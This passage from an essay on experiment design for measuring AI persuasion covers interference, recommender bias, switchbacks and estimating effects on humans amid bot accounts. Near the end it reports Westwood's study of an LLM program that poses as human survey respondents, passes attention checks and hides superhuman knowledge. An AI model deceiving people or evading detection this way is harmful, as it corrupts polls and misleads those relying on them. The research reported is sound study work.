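An account's influence also depends on how persuasive each view is. Suppose each post by the new model is 20 percent more persuasive per view. In the closed feed of ten accounts, the upgraded accounts would have 2.4 times as much influence as the others (133 × 1.2 against 67), but upgrading every account would raise total influence by only 20 percent. An evaluator who attributed the 2.4-fold difference to a more persuasive model would mostly be reporting the effect of the ranking algorithm.

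### Biases measured in real marketplaces

eBay ran into this problem early. Wang, in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, describes a test on sellers in which buyers simply move from the control sellers to the treated ones. The test shows a gain, but eBay sells nothing extra.

Blake and Coey (2014), in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, measured the error in an eBay experiment that sent marketing emails to only some users. Users who receive an email and then buy or bid compete with the control group for the same goods, which lowers the control group's purchases. According to the summary by Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference*, simply comparing the two groups exaggerated the emails' effect about twofold.

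The best evidence on sellers comes from Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) tested a higher fee for hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters, then randomised individual listings in 25 percent of the clusters and whole clusters in the other 75 percent. LinkedIn used the same kind of double experiment to look for interference. In the individual test, the fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. Cluster randomisation removed 19.76 percent of that estimate, leaving about 0.277. The individual test overstated the effect because guests who avoided the more expensive listings could book a control listing instead, which they couldn't do if every host paid the higher fee. The true bias is probably larger than a fifth, because some guests still compared listings from different clusters.

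Holtz and colleagues also checked whether hosts were copying one another. In a month, only 13.3 percent of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and 21.3 percent looked at at least one local listing. These low rates make competition for guests a more likely cause than social influence.

A simple comparison underestimates the AI's effect when people repeat its arguments, and overestimates it when accounts take views from one another. Both happen on a social platform. Suppose upgrading an account directly adds 2 likes per post. If all the accounts around it are upgraded too, it gains another 1.5 because their owners share its posts, and loses 1.5 because they compete with it for space. The total effect is 2, and individual randomisation gets this right only because the gain and loss happen to cancel. Now suppose the evaluator randomises by clusters of people who know one another,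 and these clusters contain 80 percent of the sharing but only 20 percent of the competition. The clustered estimate is 2 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, which is worse. An evaluator who sees the two estimates differ would naturally trust the clustered one, so it matters which kind of interference the clusters contain.

### Randomising the scarce side

Marketplace researchers can randomise either customers or listings. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that the better choice depends on which side is scarce. When there are few customers and many listings, randomising customers is unbiased, because a treated customer who books a flat leaves plenty for everyone else. Randomising listings is biased, because treated and untreated listings compete for the same few customers. When listings are scarce, the reverse is true.

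Many companies randomise the larger side anyway, since it offers a bigger sample. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, find that this advantage is mostly illusory. In a market with 100 customers and 10,000 flats, where half of the customers make a booking, randomising customers estimates the effect on total bookings with a standard error of about 10. Randomising flats gives a standard error of about 14, despite a sample 100 times as large. Either way, the data contain only 50 bookings, and 9,950 of the flats contribute a zero. Johari and Murthy prove that as a market becomes more lopsided, randomising the smaller side removes the main part of the bias, and its variance shrinks at least as fast as the variance from randomising the larger side. Their proof requires that customers' preferences not be concentrated on a few listings, which is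 less plausible for a feed where a handful of posts go viral.

A feed contains far more posts than anyone can read, so readers are the scarce side. A simpler reason to randomise readers is that one reader's choice doesn't limit another's. Any number of people can read the same post, whereas a flat booked by one guest is unavailable to the next. In the example with ten accounts, the platform could show half of the readers a feed in which all ten accounts use the new model and the other half a feed in which none do. Each account would get 50 views from each group, and the test would correctly show no effect on views. Readers are also the people whose beliefs the evaluator wants to measure.

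The comparison still has two problems, because readers in the two groups talk to one another and the evaluator learns nothing about how authors respond. If automated accounts take so many views that human authors stop posting, both groups of readers lose those authors, so the comparison does not show the loss.

### When the recommender learns from both groups

A recommendation algorithm can carry influence between people who have no contact. It usually learns from every user's clicks, including those of both groups in an experiment, so each version being tested learns partly from data that the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

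Suppose treated readers see three posts a day by the evaluated AI, and the platform hides those posts from the controls. Treated readers enjoy this style of argument, so the recommender shows more of it, which other automated accounts supply. Without the AI, everyone would see two such posts a day from other accounts. With half the readers treated, everyone sees four, and if all were treated, the recommender would have enough data on their preferences to show them six.

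| | Posts by the AI | Similar posts by other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Control readers in the test | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Treated readers in the test | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Everyone treated | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The test shows the AI adding three persuasive posts a day, whereas full deployment would add seven. The arithmetic is the same as for influence between friends, but a map of who talks to whom won't help here, because the recommender uses one person's behavior to choose posts for strangers with similar tastes.

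Brennan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found signs of this in a recommender system with millions of users. The experiment randomly assigned whole countries to a treatment that showed people more recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries, especially those whose tastes had overlapped with the treated countries' before the experiment. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern, which suggests that the influence ran mainly from treated to control countries. The analysis compares countries before and during the experiment, so the result could reflect other differences between them. Friends passing content along is an unlikely explanation, though, because people in different countries are about as socially separate as any two groups on a platform.

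A partial remedy is to train a separate copy of the recommender on each group's data, a design called data diversion. In the example, the controls' copy would never learn about the AI's style and would show two similar posts. The treated readers' copy would learn from only half as many people, so it would show four instead of six. The estimate would rise from three to five, still short of seven. A stricter version also splits the posts, so that treated readers see only treated posts. On a forum, people would then read replies to comments they can't see.

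Brennan and colleagues compared these designs in a simulation with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users took up an algorithm's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. Splitting both users and items usually reduced the bias most, and clustering reduced it least. But clustering avoided leaving either algorithm with too little data, a shortage that can create a new bias in the opposite direction.

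Shared data can even make the worse of two systems win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. Such an algorithm must divide its time between exploring, or trying options it has little data on, and exploiting the best option found so far.

Suppose two AIs post arguments on a forum. The first uses a tenth of its posts for experiments, which average 5 upvotes, and repeats the best argument it has found in the rest, which get 10, so it averages 9.5. The second always repeats whatever has done best so far. Deployed alone, the second would settle too early on an argument that gets 8 upvotes, and would average 1.5 less than the first. But when a test lets them see each other's results, the second copies the argument that gets 10 without running any experiments, so it averages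 10 and wins the test.

Li and colleagues prove that sharing data causes this reversal when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little, but preserves the ranking when it is worse because it explores too much. They also propose a check that companies can run during a normal product launch, as they give the apparent winner a growing share of users. If average performance falls as that share grows, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. A platform can separate two recommenders' training data if it is willing to pay for it. But upvotes on a public forum are visible to every automated account, so an evaluator who compares two persuasive AIs there can't stop either from learning from the other.

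### When an advertising system picks the audience

Buying advertisements is one of the few ways for an outsider to run a randomised experiment on a large platform. Meta and Google offer tools that compare two versions of an advertisement, but the platform's algorithm still targets each version at the people most likely to respond to it. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) documents this "divergent delivery" in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit.

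Researchers tested 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, reaching 96,150 people between 18 and 40 in the Detroit area. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4 percent for patrol officers, whose advertisements pictured a man. The share of women differed by more than six percentage points between two public service announcements included for comparison. These gaps are modest, and the researchers could have corrected for them by reweighting if the audiences had differed only in gender. But Facebook reported only a few characteristics, and its algorithm selects people using far more detailed information that advertisers never see.

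The imbalance can reverse the result. In this invented example, message A is more persuasive than message B for every kind of reader.

| | Undecided readers | Committed readers | Share of its audience undecided | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 points | 1 point | 20% | 1.6 points |
| Message B | 3 points | 0.5 points | 80% | 2.5 points |

B appears to win because the algorithm showed it mainly to people who were easier to persuade.

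Comparing each message with a control group that doesn't see it solves a different problem, displacement. Meta's version, the Lift test, runs the usual auction for both groups, but replaces the advertisement with the next-best one just before a control user would see it. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen without the campaign. The test measures the effect of message A on A's audience and of message B on B's audience. Braun and Schwartz point out that subtracting one result from the other still compares different people.

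Meta's own data support this. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) checked 3,204 Lift tests and 181,890 tests that compared ad versions without using a control group. Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them access to the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise each user for targeting. The two groups in a test differed on a characteristic by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in 0.16 percent of comparisons for Lift tests and 22 percent for the others.

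Burtch and colleagues are more hopeful than Braun and Schwartz about removing the imbalance. They looked for tests in which both versions had the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding and placement. Only three tests in the sample met the strictest criteria. These showed no imbalance, and neither did 17 more from a two-year search or one that the researchers set up themselves. The researchers checked the 72 targeting numbers as well as age and gender, which largely answers the objection about hidden characteristics, at least for those 21 tests. An outside evaluator could copy the settings but couldn't repeat that check.

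A platform forecasting the effect of a real campaign should let the algorithm choose each message's audience, but a developer comparing two models has to keep the audiences the same. Any personalised feed, not just an advertising system, can send two models' posts to different readers. If Meta showed the invitations with and without payment to different kinds of people, this may also affect Chen and colleagues' finding that offering a dollar lowered the recruitment cost per chatbot conversation.

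### Randomising pairs of readers and accounts

An evaluator can randomise both readers and accounts instead of choosing one. In *Multiple Randomization Designs*, Bajari, Burdick and colleagues (2021) randomise buyers and sellers separately, then use both assignments to decide which treatment each buyer-seller pair gets. In the simplest version, a pair gets the treatment only if both the buyer and the seller were assigned to it.

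Five of the ten accounts have an upgraded version of their posts, which only the treated half of the readers see. Each half of the readers provides 500 views.

| | Views of each upgraded account | Views of each other account |
|---|---|---|
| Treated readers | 67 | 33 |
| Control readers | 50 | 50 |

Three of the four cells contain untreated pairs. The 2024 version of *Multiple Randomization Designs* explains that randomisation makes these pairs alike at the start, but spillover can make them differ by the end. Here, the ordinary accounts get 33 views from treated readers and 50 from control readers, so they each lost 17 views to competition. The upgraded accounts each gained 17. These changes cancel out, which shows the evaluator that the new model moved views between accounts without creating any. A test that randomised only accounts would have shown the gap between upgraded and ordinary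 accounts, but not that it came from moving views between them.

Johari and colleagues found that a well-chosen design of this kind is unbiased when either customers or listings are very scarce, and has fairly low bias in between. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) develops significance tests that compare the real result of such an experiment with the results under reshuffled assignments.

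For persuasion, the design measures exposure better than belief. A platform can count how often a reader viewed each account, but the reader has a single opinion about the ballot measure, and no survey can divide it among the accounts that shaped it. The evaluator can still compare the opinions of treated and control readers, but that uses only the reader half of the design. It also requires the platform to show two people different versions of the same account. This is easy with private messages but awkward in public threads, where a control reader may see an angry reply to a post that says something else in their version.

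### Tests on the posting side

A platform might want to know how ranking affects the accounts themselves, such as whether ranking labelled AI accounts lower makes their operators give up, or whether a boost for new human authors keeps them posting. To find out, it has to apply different ranking rules to different accounts and still show each reader a single list.

Counterfactual interleaving does this by ranking all posts twice. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) describes the version that Facebook Marketplace introduced, which ranks every item first as if the new rule applied to everyone and then under the old rule. Each treated item takes its position from the first list and each control item from the second. In the example with ten accounts, an upgraded account would get the position it would have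 if all ten were upgraded, which brings 100 views. A control account would get the position it would have if none were upgraded, which also brings 100, so the false doubling disappears.

Sometimes a treated item and a control item should both go in the same position. Facebook Marketplace kept such conflicts rare by putting only about 1 percent of sellers in the test, but on a smaller platform that would be too few sellers to detect an effect. Settling conflicts with a coin toss puts the smaller group at a disadvantage. If 5 percent of the accounts are treated and 95 percent are controls, almost every top position that should go to a treated post should also go to a control post, so the treated posts are pushed down too often. Wang and Ba's remedy is to give the smaller group a better chance of keeping its place.

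Interleaving corrects for competition at a single moment, but it can fail when later rankings depend on earlier ones. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its advertising system tended to overestimate how well an advertisement would do, so it lowered the advertisement's score during the day if results fell short of the prediction. The researchers tested a gentler correction on 10 percent of advertisements, with another 10 percent as controls. Simulations had consistently favoured the gentler correction, but the interleaved test measured a 27 percent fall in views (confidence interval 15 to 38 percent) and a 21 percent fall in the value of sales.

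Zhu and colleagues argue that the gentler correction let treated advertisements keep high scores for longer and so build up a worse record of missed predictions. That record then lowered their position when the system ranked all advertisements under the same rule. Nobody observed a full launch, so the true effect is unknown. But if they are right, treated and control advertisements scored under the same rule should start the day with similar scores and then drift apart, and the researchers found that they did. Any platform can run this check on its own interleaved tests.

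Social feeds also have feedback loops. A loop that limits how often a reader sees the same account dampens the effect, as Tencent's correction does, so a test would tend to understate it. A loop that promotes posts with many early likes could make a test overstate the effect, because a small initial advantage grows.

A more basic limitation of interleaving for studying persuasion is that every reader sees both treated and control accounts, so there is no untreated group whose beliefs the evaluator could use for comparison. Interleaving can measure how much reach an AI account gains, but the evaluator needs another experiment to measure how that reach affects opinion.

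LinkedIn changes what readers see and measures how authors respond. This works only if most of an author's readers are in the same experimental group. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* reports that about 30 percent of an author's audience, weighted by past interactions, used to end up in the wrong group. Discarding every author with more than 20 percent in the wrong group removed 85 percent of authors and barely helped, because the discarded authors' readers still followed the remaining authors. An algorithm that removes the worst-affected authors a few at a time, and reassigns their readers after each round, brought the share in the wrong group below 10 percent. A platform could use this method to test whether human authors post less when automated accounts draw away their readers.

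### Changing the order of posts

A newer design leaves every post as it is and changes only how soon people see it. Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2026) developed it in *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* for price experiments, where charging two customers different prices for the same hotel room can anger them or break the law. They randomly divide items into a treated set, an untreated set of the same size, and a "placebo" set of the remaining items, which are also untreated. They then divide customers into two groups, one that sees treated items at the top of the list, placebo items in the middle and untreated items at the bottom, and another that sees the reverse. Each item is available to everyone at the same price, but the first group has far more contact with the treatment because people pay most attention to the top of a list.

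The design includes a placebo set because most experiments treat only a few percent of items. Without it, the untreated set would be much larger than the treated one and would have better items at the top, so the two groups of customers would see lists of different quality. In simulations based on hotel searches on Expedia, the design had less bias and variance than randomising individual items, and much less variance than randomising clusters.

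Prioritised ranking suits persuasion on a public forum better than most marketplace designs do. The AI posts publicly, each thread has only one version, and each reader is in either a high-exposure or a low-exposure group. The evaluator can survey the beliefs of both groups. Suppose readers in the high-exposure group see eight of the AI's posts in a week and readers in the low-exposure group see two. If the survey finds that average support differs by 0.6 points, and each post has the same effect, then the effect is 0.1 points per post.

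The simple division assumes that a ninth post matters as much as a first, which is doubtful. Habibi and colleagues' method for estimating the effect of full treatment won't help, because it adds up clicks or bookings from the top of the list downwards, and a change in belief can't be tied to a position in the list. The design also makes the feed worse for everyone during the test, because it puts the needs of the experiment ahead of relevance. And it has been tested only in simulations, with hotel customers who were assumed not to influence one another.

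### Switching the whole platform on and off

A switchback avoids competition between treated and control accounts by never having both at once. The evaluator divides time into periods and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the treatment is on or off for the whole platform. In the example with ten accounts, every account gets 100 views in both kinds of period, so the test correctly finds no effect. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) reports that ride-hailing companies and online marketplaces use switchbacks widely.

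The weakness is carryover, where a treatment continues to affect outcomes after it has ended. Bojinov and colleagues derive the best schedule for randomizing treatment given the length of carryover, and a way to estimate that length from data. Carryover can be long enough to cause problems even in shopping. Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking, so last week's treatment may affect a booking made today.

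Beliefs carry over from one day to the next much more than view counts do. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin each day to decide whether the treatment is on, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives to the next day. If the treatment adds *a* on each day it is on, leaving it on permanently produces a total effect of *a* / (1 − *r*). But the average difference between "on" days and "off" days is only *a*, because the effect left over from earlier days raises both equally on average. The switchback therefore recovers a fraction 1 − *r* of the total.

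View counts depend mostly on today's ranking, so the daily survival rate *r* of an effect on them might be 0.1. For beliefs, an *r* of 0.97 leaves about 40 percent of the effect after a month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations with GPT-4o.

| Outcome | Added per day | Survives to the next day | Switchback estimate | Total effect | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
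| Views | 10 | 10% | 10 | 11.1 | 90% |
| Support score | 0.1 points | 97% | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3% |

The same experiment would be nearly right about views and miss almost all of the effect on opinion.

One remedy is to discard the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) proves that, when effects fade at a steady rate, the error in a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it takes at least eight times as long. Discarding the burn-in data improves on that considerably. For views, a burn-in of a day or two would be enough. For beliefs that fade by 3 percent a day, it takes 76 days for 90 percent of an earlier effect to disappear, so a year has room for fewer than five periods, and an election or a war would probably fall into one of them.

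Even that is optimistic, because the last part of a change in belief seems to fade more slowly than the first, and no practical burn-in would remove it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later comparison with expert persuaders, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, whereas steady fading at 3 percent a day would have left at most 1 percent.

A platform full of automated accounts has additional sources of carryover. Accounts that copied the AI's best arguments while it was on can keep posting them after it is off, and a recommender that learned to promote such arguments won't stop immediately. Both effects can change view counts as well as beliefs, so the evaluator should check how quickly exposure returns to normal before trusting a switchback, even for measuring clicks.

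The evaluator can give each community its own schedule for turning the AI on and off, rather than switching the whole platform at once. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) analyses such designs, with separate randomisation for each unit and an assumed limit on how long carryover lasts. Many communities on different schedules provide more comparisons in the same number of weeks, and an event that affects all of them no longer coincides with a single condition. But people who belong to several communities carry arguments from those where the AI is on to those where it is off. For beliefs, the assumed limit on carryover would also have to be many months. Each community would then switch so rarely that the evaluator might as well assign it to one condition for the whole experiment.

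## Can the effect on people be found when no one knows which accounts are human?

Whether an evaluator randomises people, clusters, readers or weeks, the result is an average over accounts. If some of those accounts are automated, the average mixes the AI's effect on people with its effect on software. An evaluator can try to separate the two effects statistically, or measure only people with verified identities.

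### Dropping, weighting and extrapolating

On the invented forum, 7,000 of the 10,000 accounts are human. Suppose that meeting the evaluated AI raises people's support by 2 points and lowers the recorded support of automated accounts by 1 point, because many operators have told their accounts to argue back. Assume for now that the accounts don't influence one another. An experiment on all the accounts would then give an average effect of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points.

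A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 2,400 of the automated accounts and 700 of the people. Of the 6,900 unflagged accounts, 91.3 percent are human, compared with 22.6 percent of the 3,100 flagged accounts. The simplest remedy is to drop the flagged accounts, which raises the estimate to 1.74 points. But this also removes 700 people from the sample, and the 600 automated accounts that remain are the ones best at passing for human.

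The evaluator could instead keep every account and weight it by its probability of being human. This includes the 700 people again, but the estimate is only 1.53 because automated accounts still have some weight in both groups.

A better use of the flagged accounts is to compare them with the others. The AI's effect is 1.74 points among the unflagged accounts, which are 91.3 percent human, and −0.32 points among the flagged accounts, which are 22.6 percent human. The effect therefore rises 0.03 points for each additional percentage point of humans. At that rate, the effect in a group that is 100 percent human would be 1.74 + 8.7 × 0.03 = 2 points.

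| Method | Estimate (effect on people = 2) |
|---|---|
| Use all accounts | 1.10 |
| Weight by probability of being human | 1.53 |
| Drop flagged accounts | 1.74 |
| Extrapolate to 100 percent human | 2.00 |

The evaluator needs to know only the human share of each group, not which accounts are human, but the shares must differ between groups. If a weak detector splits the forum into one half that is 80 percent human and another that is 60 percent human, the extrapolated estimate of the effect on people is twice the first half's effect minus the second's. The variance of this estimate is five times that of the effect measured in either half, so the evaluator needs about five times as many accounts to get the same precision.

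### The human total treatment effect

Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, apply this kind of extrapolation to platforms where accounts also influence one another through a network that nobody has mapped. They want to estimate the human total treatment effect (H-TTE), which is people's average outcome if every account received the treatment minus their average outcome if none did:

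H-TTE<sub>t</sub> = (1/N<sub>H</sub>) × Σ [Y<sub>i,t</sub>(all treated) − Y<sub>i,t</sub>(none treated)].

The sum runs over the N<sub>H</sub> people on the platform, and Y<sub>i,t</sub> is person *i*'s expected outcome in period *t*. This is the total effect, averaged over people only. Automated accounts receive the treatment too, and if it changes what they post, the effect includes the consequences for people.

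The researchers have no map of the network, so they use causal message passing, a method with roots in statistical physics. Shirani and Bayati (2023) introduced it in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*. Each account's outcome depends on "messages" from all the others, and each message depends on its sender's treatment and previous outcome. With 10,000 accounts, there are 10,000 × 10,000 influences, too many to estimate separately. But if each influence is small and they vary independently, their differences average out in a large population. The average outcome then depends only on the current treated share and the average outcome one period earlier. An evaluator can learn this relationship by changing the treated share over time and recording how the average responds.

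In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026), Tan, Shirani and colleagues at Amazon and Stanford applied the method to two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participating units, in a setting comparable to drivers in a ride-sharing service. They compared the results with those of a method that used the actual network. The two methods gave the same direction of effect for every metric, and the same result on statistical significance for the metric that mattered most to the company's decision. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true effects in those experiments, some of the researchers had also developed the network-based method, and the analysis treated all units as one type.

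Overman and colleagues add account types in four steps. They start with each account's probability of being human, which would come from a detector. They sort the accounts into layers by that probability and, within each layer, form groups that happened to receive more or less treatment. Then they fit one equation to the average outcomes of all the groups in all periods. Finally, they use the fitted equation to project people's outcomes with everyone treated and with no one treated. The equation, called a state-evolution equation because it describes how the state of the platform changes from one period to the next, is

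ν<sub>S,t</sub> = δ<sub>H</sub>q<sub>S</sub> + δ<sub>A</sub>(1 − q<sub>S</sub>) + [τ<sub>H</sub>q<sub>S</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>(1 − q<sub>S</sub>)]π<sub>S,t</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>π<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>ν<sub>t−1</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>π<sub>t</sub>ν<sub>t−1</sub>.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ν<sub>S,t</sub> | Average outcome of group S in period *t* |
| ν<sub>t−1</sub> | Average outcome of all accounts in the previous period |
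| q<sub>S</sub> | Average probability of being human in group S |
| π<sub>S,t</sub> and π<sub>t</sub> | Treated share of group S and of the whole platform |
| δ<sub>H</sub> and δ<sub>A</sub> | Baselines for people and for automated accounts |
| τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> | Direct effects on people and on automated accounts |
| λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and λ<sub>3</sub> | Influence of other accounts' current treatment, of their previous outcomes, and of the two combined |

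The three λs stand for *m*α, *m*β and *m*γ in the original. Here *m* = m<sub>H</sub>q + m<sub>A</sub>(1 − q), where q is the human share of the platform, and m<sub>H</sub> and m<sub>A</sub> are the average strengths of other accounts' influence on a person and on an automated account. The evaluator knows the outcomes, treated shares and average probabilities, and estimates the seven coefficients (two δs, two τs and three λs) by least squares.

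To project outcomes for people, the evaluator sets q<sub>S</sub> to 1. Suppose the fitted baselines are both 25, the direct effects are 2 for people and −1 for automated accounts, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are both 0.5, λ<sub>3</sub> is 0, and 70 percent of accounts are human.

| Period | People, everyone treated | All accounts, everyone treated | People, no one treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
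| 1 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 50 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 50 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Long run | 54.1 | 53.2 | 50 |

In period 2, for example, people's average is 25 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 51.6 = 53.3. The total treatment effect on people grows to 4.1 points, about twice the direct effect of 2. The total effect across all accounts is only 3.2 points.

The evaluator can recover the coefficients only if the experiment contains enough variation. The human share must vary across groups, and the amount of treatment must vary both among groups with a high human share and among groups with a low one. The platform's treated share and average outcome must also change over time. Overman and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold and the model is correct, the estimate approaches the true effect as the platform grows.

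A test needs at least four periods, though they state that three are enough. The equation has four parts that are the same for every group in a given period (a constant and the three λ terms), and three periods can't separate four unknowns.

### Results on a simulated platform

Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts, half representing people and half representing automated accounts. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played all 200, with instructions to be generally optimistic when playing a person and cynical when playing an automated account. In each round, an account saw four discussion threads, and the outcome was the number of threads it liked or replied to. Threads with more replies were more likely to appear, so accounts influenced what others saw.

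The treatment replaced one of the four threads with a sponsored story about a couple who had met on the site. After four rounds without treatment, each account had a 20 percent chance of getting the story in each of the next four rounds, then a 50 percent chance for four rounds, then 80 percent for four more. The researchers reran the simulation from the same starting point, both with the story shown to everyone and with it shown to no one, which gave the true effect.

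Over ten runs, showing everyone the story raised people's engagement by 0.505 threads and lowered automated accounts' engagement by 0.418. These effects nearly cancelled, so the average effect was +0.043. The researchers tested the new method with classifiers of three quality levels and compared it with standard estimators. The errors in the table are averages over the 12 rounds after treatment began.

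| Estimator | Average estimate (effect on people = 0.505) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| New method, classifier wrong about 8% of accounts | 0.605 | 0.101 |
| New method, classifier wrong about 2% of accounts | 0.475 | 0.037 |
| New method, classifier wrong about 1% of accounts | 0.389 | 0.116 |
| Causal message passing without account types | 0.022 | 0.483 |
| Difference in means | −0.022 | 0.527 |
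| Difference in means, suspected bots dropped | −0.028 | 0.533 |
| Difference in means, weighted by probability | −0.028 | 0.533 |

Ordinary causal message passing came close to the effect on all accounts, which was only 0.043, but not to the effect on people. More surprisingly, the estimator that dropped suspected bots gave an estimate near zero. At least nine in ten of the remaining accounts were human, so the leftover bots can't explain this failure. The likely reason is that accounts received a new assignment every round. People in the control group had often seen the story in an earlier round, and they read the same threads as everyone else.

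The simulation therefore isn't a fair test of filtering. An evaluator could correct for both problems by dropping suspected bots and then applying causal message passing to the remaining accounts, but Overman and colleagues did not test that combination.

If people who had just seen the story engaged no more than those who hadn't, as the near-zero result suggests, then the direct effect was tiny and most of the 0.505 came through other accounts or earlier rounds. The λ terms in the equation are the same for every group, so the fitted model can give people and automated accounts different responses only through τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub>. For the new method to succeed, those coefficients must have absorbed the indirect effects. This could happen because the treated share rose over the test, so anything that increased over time among people but not among bots looked like a response to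 treatment.

The projected total can still be right in that case, but an evaluator shouldn't interpret τ<sub>H</sub> as the direct effect. A more serious danger is a news event late in the test, when the treated share is highest. It could affect people but not automated accounts, and the method might attribute the change to the AI. Randomizing the order of the treated shares, instead of always increasing them, would reduce this risk.

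The equation also conflicts with the researchers' assumptions, which allow other accounts to influence people more strongly than they influence bots. If they do, groups with a larger share of people should respond more strongly to other accounts, but the equation uses the platform-wide average strength of influence for every group. Letting that strength vary with a group's human share would add three coefficients and require more data.

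### Where the method could fail on a real platform

The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the accounts with a score of 0.8 should be human. In the forum example, suppose the evaluator believes that the flagged group is 30 percent human and the unflagged group 80 percent, when the true shares are 22.6 and 91.3 percent. The line is then too steep and the evaluator extends it too far, so the estimate is 2.56 points instead of 2.

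The simulated scores had this fault. Given how the researchers generated them, an account that the middle classifier scored at 0.8 was almost certainly human. Underconfident scores should push the estimate up, and the estimates did fall, from 0.605 to 0.475 to 0.389, as the classifiers improved and their scores became less underconfident. But the last estimate is 23 percent too low, so something else was lowering them. The middle classifier's estimate may therefore be so accurate partly because two errors cancelled.

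Overman and colleagues suggest instead that a better classifier leaves less variation in group composition for the model to use. This explanation is hard to accept because better scores should make the groups differ more in their human share. Chance may also have affected the result, given ten runs of 200 accounts.

All three classifiers were far better than a real evaluator could expect. Even the weakest would score a random person above a random bot about 97 percent of the time. In the tests by Trokhymovych and colleagues, the best text classifier reached 72 percent on real AI-powered bots.

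Good calibration doesn't help if people wrongly flagged as bots react differently from other people. Suppose the 700 people flagged on the forum are committed partisans whom the AI doesn't move, while it moves the other 6,300 by 2 points. The true average effect on people is then 1.8 points. Extrapolation gives 2.06, while dropping the flagged accounts gives 1.74, which is closer.

The method also assumes that every account is either human or automated and stays that way. But a person might start using a chatbot to answer the evaluated AI, or an operator might buy a person's dormant account. If the treatment causes such changes, the groups' shares of human accounts change during the test, and the probabilities calculated beforehand are no longer accurate.

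Coordinated networks create another difficulty. The mathematics relies on many independent influences averaging out, but one operator can change the behaviour of a thousand accounts on the same day, so their influence doesn't average out, however large the platform is.

Language models are also a poor substitute for people when the size of an effect matters. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) had models play 20,000 voters in a repeat of the Facebook experiment on turnout. As in the original, messages showing that friends had voted worked better than plain reminders, and the effect spread to people who hadn't received a message. But the effects differed in size from the real ones. The dating simulation was easier than a live platform in one respect, because all of its simulated people had the same personality instructions,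 including that success stories motivated them.

Even a perfect estimate would not give the removal effect, because the automated accounts are present in both projected worlds. The human share of the whole platform never changed during the experiment, so the data can't be used to estimate how the λs would differ if the bots were gone. Setting that share to 1 therefore does not estimate the result for a platform without bots. Measuring the removal effect requires an experiment that removes automated accounts from what some people or communities see.

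### Following verified people

An evaluator can avoid classifying accounts by recruiting a panel of people, checking who they are, and surveying them while they use the platform. Panel members still see automated accounts, as they should in an estimate of the added-exposure effect, but the average includes only the panel members' responses. Surveys also measure beliefs, whereas Overman and colleagues' method needs an outcome for every account in every period, which in practice means clicks or posts.

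A panel does not remove interference, so an evaluator who wants to measure the total effect still has to treat whole communities and survey the panel members in them.

The panel may also contain AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It takes on an invented person's age, income and politics, remembers its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, and usually declined tasks that would have revealed superhuman knowledge, such as reciting the Constitution. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such AI respondents could have changed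 which candidate led in each poll.

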